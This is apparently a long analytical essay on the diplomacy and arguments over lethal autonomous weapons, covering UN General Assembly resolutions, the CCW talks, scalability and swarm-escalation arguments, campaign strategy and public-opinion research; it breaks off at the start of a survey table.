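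In 2025 Austria introduced the draft on behalf of 22 states, and its delegate told the committee that a legal framework with "clear red lines" remained an Austrian priority. The sponsors kept human rights law and the longer list of dangers, now described as dangers to "international peace and security", the UN Charter's phrase for the organisation's main purpose. Their request was modest. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the Assembly called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations.

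These resolutions include both human rights and security language, but in separate paragraphs. The Assembly did not connect the two, for example by treating an arms race as a threat to the right to life. This suited a coalition of more than 150 states, since a government that cared about only one of these concerns could still vote for the whole text.

### Seventy-five replies

The Assembly's main request in 2023 was for the Secretary-General to collect opinions. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the resulting United Nations report, has 179 pages, most of which reproduce the replies in full.

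It contains 75 replies. Forty-four came from UN members, including two joint replies, and 59 member states took part, counting those named in the joint replies. The State of Palestine, the European Union and the ICRC each sent one, and civil society sent 28.

The UN's summary of states' views does not show how many raised human rights or dignity and how many raised security dangers. Its drafters attributed opinions to "several States" or "many States" without naming them, and wrote "the view was expressed" where only one may have held it. The names of the civil-society groups that replied give a rough idea of who was interested, though they do not show what each group argued. Three of the 28 replies came from or included human-rights organisations: Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, and a group from Paraguay that included Amnesty's branch there. About a dozen came from groups with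 peace, disarmament, arms control, security or war in their names.

The summary shows that states had broader concerns than the Assembly's usual phrase suggests. They called for concerns from "humanitarian, human rights, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives" to be addressed together. When the sponsors drafted resolution 79/62 a few months later, they went back to the 2023 list, which did not include human rights.

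The replies discussed human control in more detail than any resolution did. Many states stressed its importance, and several rejected "nominal human input", meaning human action that makes no real difference to how the weapon selects or attacks a target. By that standard, it would not be enough for an officer to approve each recommendation after a glance. States also wanted people to be able to limit a weapon's targets, area and duration, change its mission and switch it off, as the Geneva draft later recommended. Their main reasons were compliance with the law and accountability.

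In their replies, however, several states wanted to exclude certain missile-defence systems, which they described as defensive and running on deterministic software. The replies also included the views that humanitarian concerns alone did not justify restricting a weapon and that no single standard of human control would be appropriate.

### Two days in New York

In resolution 79/62 the Assembly also decided to hold open consultations, which took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Every UN member could attend, along with observer states, international organisations, the ICRC, scientists, companies and campaigners, and officials from 96 countries came. The Assembly asked participants to discuss the Secretary-General's report, including matters "that may thus far not have been discussed in detail" in Geneva. That wording politely restated a complaint by Human Rights Watch that the Geneva talks had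 overlooked important concerns.

Unlike earlier UN meetings, this one had a mandate broad enough to cover both the danger to a man at a checkpoint and the danger from swarms of weapons. But the Assembly had asked only for a better understanding of the issues, not for an agreed text. It invited the chair of the Geneva experts to describe their progress but gave him no instructions.

### Guterres and the 2026 deadline

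The moral objection came mainly from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. In March 2019 he told the Geneva experts that machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and that international law should prohibit them. He repeated the phrases around the New York consultations in 2025. This is the plainest statement of the objection to delegating decisions to kill to machines, and it would apply even if the machines were accurate. He did not derive it from any article on human rights. His words offer little to persuade someone who does not share the repugnance, but he was addressing governments and probably wanted to set a limit more than to win an argument.

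Guterres was more cautious when he proposed a rule. In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper of July 2023, he asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight "and which cannot be used in compliance with" IHL, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. The more natural reading is that a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned. A machine that could be used in compliance with IHL without human control would then not be banned, even though he had called such machines repugnant. The wording could also mean that either condition is enough, which would ban such a machine.

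Guterres and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for the same deadline in October 2023. The Assembly never adopted the date. In 2024 it noted Guterres's "repeated calls" to conclude negotiations urgently, without mentioning the year, and asked the Geneva experts to finish their mandate, preferably by the end of 2025. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that he and Spoljaric appealed again in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

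In November he sent a video message to the CCW's Review Conference, urging states to prevent "the use and spread of these merciless weapons". The sentence combines Heyns's point about mercy with the arms controllers' fear that the weapons would spread. That week the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, also called for a treaty. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he pointed to the pace of technological development and the risk that the weapons could soon become widely accessible. The UN's most senior human-rights official was therefore making an argument about proliferation. The conference gave the experts until 2028, so the deadline will pass without a treaty.

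### A stronger text on nuclear weapons

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but states can still choose stronger or weaker verbs for them. In November 2025 the First Committee also voted on a draft about artificial intelligence in the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to a United Nations account, the Assembly "demanded" in that draft that human control and oversight be maintained until states eliminate nuclear weapons. In its resolutions on autonomous weapons, the Assembly had stressed the importance of the role of humans but had not demanded human control.

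The demand lost votes for the nuclear draft, which passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The draft on autonomous weapons received 156 votes in the same session. The nine opponents of the nuclear draft included Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all of which have nuclear weapons. Sponsors who want a rule on autonomous weapons might expect similar losses, which is probably one reason they have asked for consultations and progress in Geneva instead.

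Most governments would accept more than that. Stop Killer Robots' briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) lists 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but at least 33 of the 163 states that voted for the October resolution are not among them.

The campaign also describes a way to avoid the veto without going through the Assembly. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. States could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did in the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states that most want a treaty were increasingly willing to negotiate outside the CCW, but that much would depend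 on what the Geneva experts achieve in 2027 and 2028.

Either route would let a majority draft the ban on targeting people that the Geneva talks left out. The treaty would still not bind states that refused to join it. That is a bigger problem for stopping an arms race than for limiting how a country's own forces may kill, because one major power outside the treaty could keep the race going.

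## How did those who feared mass killing or loss of control make their case?

The main purpose of the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) was to prevent an arms race. The institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, hosted the letter, and AI researchers announced it on 28 July at the opening of one of their field's main conferences. It has 34,378 signatures, including those of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk.

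The signatories described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. They thought that if any major military power pressed ahead with developing them, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear bombs, they argued, the weapons need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Sooner or later terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing would get them on the black market. The signatories considered them ideal for assassinations and for "selectively killing a particular ethnic group".

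### The same ban for different reasons

The campaign had been asking for a ban since 2013, mostly on other grounds. When Human Rights Watch emailed the computer scientist Stuart Russell that February to ask for his support, it said robots might shoot children playing with toy guns and argued that robots would lack the compassion that can hold a soldier back. The researchers' letter, which came three months after *Mind the Gap*, does not mention mistaken targets, compassion, responsibility, dignity or human rights. The signatories even accepted that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians without creating new tools for killing. Their reasons would all hold even if the weapons were accurate, since a warlord choosing victims by ethnicity would want accurate weapons.

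The campaigners and the researchers differed more in emphasis than in belief. Human Rights Watch had warned of a "robotic arms race" when the campaign launched, and the researchers borrowed the campaign's standard when they called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots publicised the researchers' letter on its website and kept a tally of the signatures. A week after the letter came out, Asaro's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* discussed it alongside the 70th anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although he had based his 2012 case on the need for human judgement about each killing.

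The word "offensive" could narrow the letter's ban, however. The gun at the south checkpoint fires only at people who approach it, so a government could call it defensive. The ban would then leave in place a gun that the campaign's treaty would have removed.

### Killing without soldiers

Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. He had spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty and belonged to a local committee of Human Rights Watch. His 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the parties to the CCW invited him to Geneva in 2015 as an AI expert. Some delegates found the idea of autonomy mysterious, so he compared the weapons to a chess program, whose author presses "start" and has no say in the moves. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates were predicting such weapons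 in 20 to 30 years, but his colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops".

Russell doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. With a rifle or a remotely piloted drone, each killing takes some of a person's time, so an army that wants to kill ten times as many people needs roughly ten times as many willing soldiers or pilots. Once software picks the targets, nobody has to attend to each weapon, and a few people can launch a great many at once. The death toll then depends on how many weapons they can buy and how many of those work.

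The table shows how many people a ruler would need for a massacre lasting one week. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Assumption | People needed to kill 100,000 | People needed to kill 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles | Each soldier kills 10 people | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Remotely piloted drones | Each pilot flies 40 drones and half of them kill someone | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Autonomous drones | Ten people unload 20 containers of 10,000 drones and half of the drones kill someone | 10 | 100 |

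If only one person in ten would agree to take part, a ruler would have to approach 100,000 people to kill 100,000 with rifles, but only 100 to kill as many with autonomous drones. The people who unload the containers of drones may not know what is inside.

In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell compared autonomous weapons with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task. If machines decide to kill, he said, "you can have as much death as you want". He added that anyone attacking with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were still more effective, and that autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands. The argument therefore applies more to governments and arms manufacturers than to a terrorist cell making drones in a workshop.

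In Geneva he had imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and a shipping container that held a million of them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, later estimated the cost of such an attack. He assumed that each drone would cost $100 and half would fail, for a cost of $200 per death, then doubled that to cover delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Aguirre thought such an attack would be about as cost-effective as a nuclear strike, and the weapons far cheaper to develop.

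Russell thought a swarm of autonomous weapons might be worse than a nuclear weapon in two ways. The swarm could kill all the men and boys aged 12 to 60 in a city and leave the buildings intact. A war fought with swarms could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

Whether a rule requiring human approval would prevent mass killing depends on how long each approval takes. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, so 70 officers could approve 100,000 killings in a day. If each decision took half an hour, it would take 6,250 officers to approve as many. Asaro wanted considered judgement on moral grounds, but it would also limit the scale of killing in a way that a glance at a screen would not. Limits on the number of engagements, like those in the Geneva draft, address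 scale more directly.

Late in 2019 Russell joined supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at the Boston home of Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. They discussed a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and a minimum explosive charge. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, was a precedent. Such a ban would rule out swarms of tiny weapons but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, and it would also permit a heavy gun at a checkpoint. Russell thought it better than nothing, but he worried that everyone would come to accept that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit. He credited the success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons partly to their moral simplicity. He had set the moral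 argument aside in 2015, but he now valued a moral rule as a practical way to prevent mass killing.

### The film

Officials were slow to understand the argument. Russell told Crowder that a very senior American defence official had assured him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never suggested there was such a risk. He wrote a one-page outline for a short film, which a production company turned into a largely different script. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

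*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes. A chief executive demonstrates on stage a palm-sized drone with face recognition, which blasts open a mannequin's skull. The rest of the film shows massacres for which nobody claims responsibility, with victims in the US Congress and at universities in several countries. The drone is entirely computer-generated, though many of Russell's colleagues thought the sales presentation was real.

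Russell presented the film in Geneva during the CCW meeting that November, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). The campaign had brought the issue to the UN with arguments about law and human judgement, and it was now promoting a film about mass murder. In a statement to Gizmodo, Russell complained that ministers and military lawyers were still arguing about whether machines could ever be "truly autonomous". He called such philosophical distinctions irrelevant beside the technology for "scalable weapons of mass destruction".

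The film soon had millions of views, and its images began to replace the Terminator in news coverage. Diplomats found it less persuasive. Russell recalls the Russian ambassador asking angrily why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell thought a wartime crash programme could produce them in less than two years. When Crowder asked whether the drones were unstoppable, as the fictional executive boasts, Russell replied, "Well, of course, he would say that". He knew of no effective defence against large swarms, but acknowledged that some of the research was classified.

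### Swarms that react to each other

The scalability argument is about deliberate mass killing, whereas Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, worried about wars that nobody wants. Jürgen Altmann had helped to found ICRAC, whose Berlin statement had raised the same fear in 2010, and Frank Sauer is a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. They used a Cold War idea of stability, in which relations between rivals are stable when neither has much reason to keep building more weapons and neither is tempted to strike first in a crisis.

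They expected an arms race because the weapons would be easy to copy and countries would fear falling behind. Much of the technology comes from civilian firms, and autonomy is mostly software, which spies can steal. In 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, said his country would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things that move faster than people can react. But he conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to do so.

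The danger in a crisis comes from speed. Suppose two rivals station swarms close together during a dispute. A swarm that waits for a human decision may be destroyed before the decision arrives, so each side lets its software respond. One swarm shifts position suddenly, or the other's sensors mistake sun glint for a rocket flame. The second swarm fires rather than risk losing its weapons by waiting, and the first fires back. Programmers cannot test this encounter beforehand because neither side has access to the other's software.

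During the Cold War both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, one caused by sunlight on clouds and another by a training tape. People had at least ten minutes to check, and they held back. Altmann and Sauer fear that autonomous weapons would remove this pause. As evidence that interacting algorithms can escalate out of control, they describe two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon, which in 2011 pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. They also cite the flash crash of 2010, as Asaro had, and emphasise that it ended when automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Stock exchanges have an authority that can impose such measures, but rival armies have no equivalent.

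An accurate machine would not mistake sun glint for a rocket. But it could track an enemy swarm perfectly, comply with international humanitarian law in every shot it fired, and still be wrong about why the swarm had moved. Accuracy would therefore remove some causes of accidental war but would not reduce the time pressure.

Altmann and Sauer also thought that swarms would make deliberate attacks more tempting, because they risk no soldiers, can be cheap, and can overwhelm a defence from many directions. Swarms might kill leaders, or disable the antennas and submarines a nuclear power needs to retaliate. Even if such an attack were unlikely to succeed, knowing that a rival could attempt it would make a nuclear-armed government more nervous. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* relies on analogies for much of this, since no two swarms had ever met in a crisis. Its argument about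 escalation applies only between rivals that both have the weapons.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues repeated Heyns's simpler warning that machines would make wars easier to start.

Altmann and Sauer considered a code of conduct based on compliance with IHL, which is close to what the Geneva experts drafted in 2026. They concluded that it would not improve strategic stability. They thought an agreement to keep swarms apart and forbid attacks on nuclear weapons would help more, but doubted that states with the technology would give up the capability. They preferred a complete ban, for which the hardest problem was verification. An autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely controlled one, and its owner might switch modes by ticking a box on a screen. They proposed that every relevant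 weapon keep secure records of the data exchanged with its operators, which an international body could examine after a suspected violation.

### Would it be a catastrophe?

Many people who study threats to the whole of humanity were sceptical of the arms controllers' case. In November 2020 Aguirre addressed them in a post on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort will do the most good. Aguirre (2020), *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, combines the scalability and stability arguments, and adds that governing these weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. In both cases rivals feel pressure to hurry, and people may be unable to predict or stop what the systems do.

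Aguirre thought people could lose control of machines that did not hate them. Armies want their weapons to be predictable to their own commanders but unpredictable to the enemy, who would exploit any pattern. He expected competition to favour unpredictable weapons that react faster than anyone can intervene. He also described a dilemma about obedience. A weapon that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one, perhaps including an order to stop, while a weapon that always obeys removes one of the obstacles to atrocity.

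His main calculation weighs the soldiers whom machines would spare against the people who would die in a nuclear war. Replacing soldiers costs lives on average if

(increase in the probability of nuclear war) × (deaths in a nuclear war) > (soldiers spared).

Aguirre estimated that the weapons would save tens of thousands of soldiers at most, and that a large nuclear war would kill one billion to seven billion people. If they saved 50,000 soldiers and a war killed one billion people, an increase of one in 20,000 in the probability of war would cancel out the benefit. Nobody can measure a change that small, and the same arithmetic would favour the machines if they made nuclear war slightly less likely. The important question is therefore whether they raise or lower that probability.

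One commenter argued that it might be less likely, because leaders can back down more easily if the first clash destroys only machines. Wars between or within states were then killing 87,000 people a year, and the commenter estimated that automation could save about 650,000 lives over three decades if it cut those deaths by a quarter. Aguirre replied that this could not outweigh even a modest increase in the risk of nuclear war. The commenter eventually agreed that the nuclear risk mattered much more than these direct effects, but still thought Aguirre had exaggerated the increase.

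The commenter was more persuasive about swarms. Drones that cost $100 had a range of about 100 metres. Even better drones, flying at 20 kilometres an hour, would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. By then the explosions would have alerted the city, and most people would be indoors or in vehicles. Aguirre answered that this scenario assumed little progress in the weapons and a lot of preparation by their targets. He also thought small states and arms exporters were more dangerous than terrorists.

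Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers on catastrophic risk, similarly concluded in 2022 that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world. A 2019 forecast had expected armies to buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. The researchers thought AI in and around nuclear weapons was far more dangerous. They also observed that the public debate had mostly examined the qualities of autonomous weapons and seldom the maximum violence they might enable. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin identified four conditions for a global catastrophe: slow progress towards general AI, drones costing less than a dollar each, defences that lag behind, and armies that adopt swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians.

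Ukraine alone now builds millions of drones a year, which undermines the forecast of 2,000 attack drones. The objections about range, warning and shelter remain untested. They are good reasons to doubt that a few containers could destroy a city, but they would be less reassuring to a minority whose government controlled the streets and could send the machines house to house.

Others doubted that a ban would work. Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, argued on the same forum in 2017 that arms control succeeds only when the weapons are not vital to national security, so activists would not stop a real arms race. Bogosian also objected that remotely controlled vehicles would spare soldiers just as well, so banning autonomous ones would not make governments more reluctant to fight. This is a strong reply to the argument that autonomous weapons would make war easier, but it does not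 affect the scalability argument, because remotely controlled vehicles still need operators. When Bogosian remarked that a bullet already kills someone for a quarter of a dollar, another commenter replied that the main cost of shooting someone is labour.

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written in 2022 to advise donors, accepts that autonomous weapons are dangerous but argues that a treaty is not the most promising way to reduce the strategic risks. It says the largest organisations neglect those risks because they concentrate on humanitarian issues. It recommends talks among the few states most likely to use the weapons, aimed at confidence-building measures. Such measures could help to prevent an accidental war between two great powers, but would do little to protect people whose own government bought a swarm of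 them.

### The arguments in 2026

By 2026 part of Aguirre's estimate looked more plausible. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* reports that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. That figure is evidence about the price of the hardware, but it does not show that killing no longer depends on labour, because people still fly most of those drones. The article also credits American-Chinese dialogues, which Founders Pledge helped fund, with preparing the way for Presidents Biden and Xi's joint commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The two leaders made that commitment without a treaty or any finding about human rights, and it covers only nuclear weapons.

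Early in the year the US defence department also fell out with Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Founders Pledge, the central issue was the company's policy against allowing AI to kill without a human in the loop. A company can set such a policy for its own software without the agreement of 128 states, but its customer can look for another supplier. The policy would also limit the scale of killing only if the human took time over each decision.

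By now, those who feared mass killing were working openly with those who spoke of human rights. In September the institute, the UN human rights office, the ICRC, six governments and The Elders, a group of former leaders, cosponsored a forum in New York. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials there urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument in November. Pope Leo XIV's appeal to conscience, which the Holy See had quoted to the Geneva experts a few weeks earlier, supported the same demand without any claim about how many people the weapons might kill.

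When the November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, the Future of Life Institute responded the same day with *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). The headline continues, "We must take the issue elsewhere", and the line beneath it is "Enough is enough."

Russell had predicted in 2022 that diplomats would turn to the General Assembly, which adopted the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 after a smaller forum that worked by consensus failed to agree on it. That treaty has still not entered into force, because several states with nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

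## Would a different argument have worked better?

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons at the UN more than 13 years ago and still have no treaty. Some scholars partly blame the campaign's choice of argument. Elvira Rosert, who studies international norms at the University of Hamburg, and Frank Sauer, Altmann's co-author on swarms, both want binding rules. They jointly criticised the campaign's main argument in 2019 and its whole strategy a year later.

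### An argument that may expire

Campaigners won the landmine ban by describing the mine as a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. They then won the ban on cluster bombs partly by comparing unexploded bomblets with mines. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer observe that the campaign against killer robots took over this objection. They agree that machines cannot make the distinction and doubt that machines soon will, but they do not rule it out. If engineers succeeded, the campaign's most prominent objection would no longer hold, which Rosert and Sauer call a "possible expiration date".

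They also think the argument concedes too much in the meantime. If the objection is the danger to civilians, a government can offer to use the weapons only on the high seas or in areas without civilians, and the demand for a ban can end in only a few restrictions. The argument also implies that it is acceptable for machines to kill soldiers. Rosert and Sauer would begin with the claim that only human beings should decide to kill, which covers soldiers and does not depend on the state of the technology.

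Critics had called dignity too vague to campaign on. Rosert and Sauer answer that proportionality has no precise definition either, yet the law of war relies on it. Some also remark that a dead man is dead whoever killed him. Rosert and Sauer reply that whether a person or a machine did the killing matters even more to the society responsible, which may lose touch with humanitarian norms once no soldier bears the burden of killing. They concede that dignity is not a crucial point of reference in the Geneva talks, but expect it to do better in forums such as the General Assembly.

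The Geneva report of September 2026 supports their warning about restrictions, since it recommends limits on targets, area and duration but would still allow machines to kill soldiers. There is less support for their hopes for the General Assembly. Its first resolution on the subject, in 2023, mentioned human rights law and an arms race but not dignity, although no single government could have vetoed the word.

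### Lasers and landmines

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compared the campaign with two that succeeded. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army regularly used them. Two years later a group of states banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty.

Militaries in about 30 countries had taken an interest in lasers. When diplomats first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, they classed them as future weapons, and napalm seemed far more urgent. Opponents did better once they concentrated on one injury that everybody could imagine. Victims would go blind suddenly and permanently, doctors could do nothing for them, and their countries would have to support them afterwards. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and relied on expertise instead of shaming governments in public. Human Rights Watch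 presented blinding lasers as a human-rights concern. The United States at first opposed a ban, then became one of its leading supporters and renounced the weapons. Governments still disagreed about how much to prohibit, and the United States got the narrow rule it preferred in a closed meeting at the end. The ban covers weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances, guide missiles and destroy the sensors on tanks.

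The ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent for the dignity argument than the mine ban, because it protects soldiers and would apply even to a laser that never touched a civilian. But people recoiled from what the laser did to the eye, whereas the man shot by the gun at the south checkpoint has an ordinary bullet wound.

Mines were harder to stigmatise at first, since armies regarded them as lawful, defensive and indispensable. Campaigners published figures from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs. They calculated the cost of clearing fields and caring for survivors, and cited studies that disputed the military value of mines. They also compared mines with weapons of mass destruction, arguing that both threaten large numbers of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape control. When the CCW agreed only on weak restrictions, Canada invited sympathetic governments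 to negotiate elsewhere. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, decisions needed only a two-thirds majority, and the treaty was ready in 14 months. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States attended but tried to weaken the text.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | The same as from other weapons |
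| Victims | Few, but easy to imagine | Many, counted and photographed | Few, and hard to confirm |
| Military value | Armies could keep other lasers | Studies disputed it | Speed, fewer staff, no radio link to jam |
| What a ban covers | A device designed to blind | A device triggered by its victim | A function that software can switch on |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None in 2020; Austria since |
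| Forum | CCW, by consensus | Outside the UN, with voting | CCW, by consensus |

Rosert and Sauer put the most weight on the row about what a ban covers. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon system. The same aircraft may choose its own targets in the morning and take orders from a pilot in the afternoon without looking any different. Campaigners therefore cannot point to a particular object as the thing to ban.

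Victims of autonomous weapons are hard to identify for the same reason, whereas a surgeon can recognise a mine injury by looking at the leg. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones in Libya had "hunted down" retreating fighters. As Bode et al. (2023) recount, many journalists called this the first use of autonomous weapons in battle, but the manufacturer says the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button, and outsiders have no good way to check. Even at Zaporizhzhia, where the ages and families of the dead are known, the claim that a machine chose the target rests on a computer that Ukrainian officials took from the wreckage.

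Besides leading with dignity, Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners ask for a rule requiring human control instead of a ban on a class of weapons. The campaign was already moving towards such a rule, and by 2026 most of the Geneva draft concerned control. A control rule solved the problem of defining the weapons to be banned, but it created another that Rosert and Sauer did not foresee. Governments that would have voted against a ban could accept a requirement of "control" and then negotiate over what it meant, until Türkiye could record that it did not require constant direct control. A ban on owning mines cannot be weakened in quite that way. Rosert and Sauer also advised campaigners to press the parties to the CCW to take votes, since the treaty itself does not require consensus, but the parties have kept to consensus.

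Rosert and Sauer thought in 2020 that the campaign was too weak to leave Geneva, because only 30 parties to the CCW backed a ban and no influential government led them. They cited a theory that a new norm begins to spread by itself once about a third of all states support it. By August 2026 the campaign listed 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, about two-thirds of all states, but negotiations had still not begun. Their other condition, that the supporters include influential states, now looks more important.

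In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, Charli Carpenter notes the campaign's patience. Opponents of landmines gave up on the CCW after one failed review conference, and opponents of cluster bombs gave up after another. When the article was published, the campaign against autonomous weapons had stayed through two, partly because the pandemic disrupted meetings, and it has since stayed through a third.

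### Robots, mass destruction and data

The campaign's message has changed several times. According to Carpenter, people who objected to killer robots before 2012 often confused them with drones, and their complaints ranged from poor targeting to making war easier. Human Rights Watch sharpened the message with *Losing Humanity*. *Civil Society Responds to the AWS* (Bahçecik, 2019) traces the campaign back to a small community of experts. In that account, activists first presented the weapons as a threat to international security and to civilians in war. Later they also presented them as a new weapon of mass destruction that someone might use against people in Western countries, which is the plot of *Slaughterbots*.

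Since Bahçecik warned that such discordant approaches would make a broad coalition harder to build, more than 150 states have voted in New York for resolutions that raise concerns about civilians, arms races and armed groups together. This suggests that the mix of arguments has not been an obstacle, at least for texts that commit governments to little. A treaty would be harder to agree on, because its drafters would have to turn each concern into a rule.

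In the early 2020s the campaign took up a new theme, "digital dehumanisation", by which it means reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions that harm them. The theme extends Heyns and Docherty's complaint about targets to software that flags welfare claimants for fraud or picks suspects out of a crowd by their faces. It gives campaigners a reason to talk about policing and borders, which the Geneva talks leave out, and people who will never see a battlefield a reason to care about weapons. Rosert and Sauer had recommended something similar when they wrote about victims reduced to a data point.

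The theme has limits as an argument for a treaty. Like Docherty's privacy argument, it hardly applies to weapons that search for radars or propane tanks, and like the dignity argument, it is no stronger when there are many victims. Sri Lanka used the phrase in Geneva in August 2026 to ask for a ban on weapons aimed at people, and the experts left that ban out. States had many reasons to leave it out, so we can't conclude much about the phrase from one failure.

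### What people react to

Whether the campaign chose badly depends partly on its audiences, whose views researchers have measured directly. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter 2013) found that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed the weapons. Opposition was stronger among soldiers, veterans and their families, and strongest among troops on active duty. Polls that Ipsos later ran in many countries for Human Rights Watch found about 61 per cent opposed.

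Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons in 2020. About 66 per cent agreed that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, 53 per cent that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they would malfunction. These figures seem to support Rosert and Sauer's advice, but agreeing with a statement on a list takes little effort, and people may not know what would change their minds.

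Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how context changes Americans' views of the weapons in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He gave some people no context. He told others that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were not. The answers given without context reproduced most of the pattern in Carpenter's survey, but support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens clause, which appeals to the public conscience.

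In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of the weapons. She also thought that the Martens clause concerns what people believe is right, not what they will accept for an advantage. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had left out a scenario with inferior weapons because he expected it only to increase the opposition Carpenter had already found. He argued that most people know little about the subject, so their opinions depend on how politicians and campaigners present it. He also acknowledged that his respondents were a convenience sample and did not represent the population. Carpenter has the stronger argument about the Martens clause, because people can still believe something is wrong when they would accept it for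 an advantage. But a campaign needs public opposition that will last through a war, and Horowitz's results are discouraging on that point.

Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the suspicion that films had frightened the public. As they explain in Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. As in Carpenter's earlier survey, the name "killer robots" made no difference, and neither did asking about the films first. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction opposed the weapons more, especially when asked about the films first, but they were a small minority. A better name would probably not have won over many more people.

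The most informative experiment is in *Algorithmic Aversion*, for which Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka of Charles University in Prague surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022, with quotas for gender and party. Everyone read that a UN-backed force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria had found a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose human pilot chose the target or one whose computer program chose it. Either drone might kill civilians by mistake. The researchers varied what they told people about the risk of hitting civilians, supposedly based on earlier operations, and asked which drone the commander should use.

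| What people read about the risk to civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
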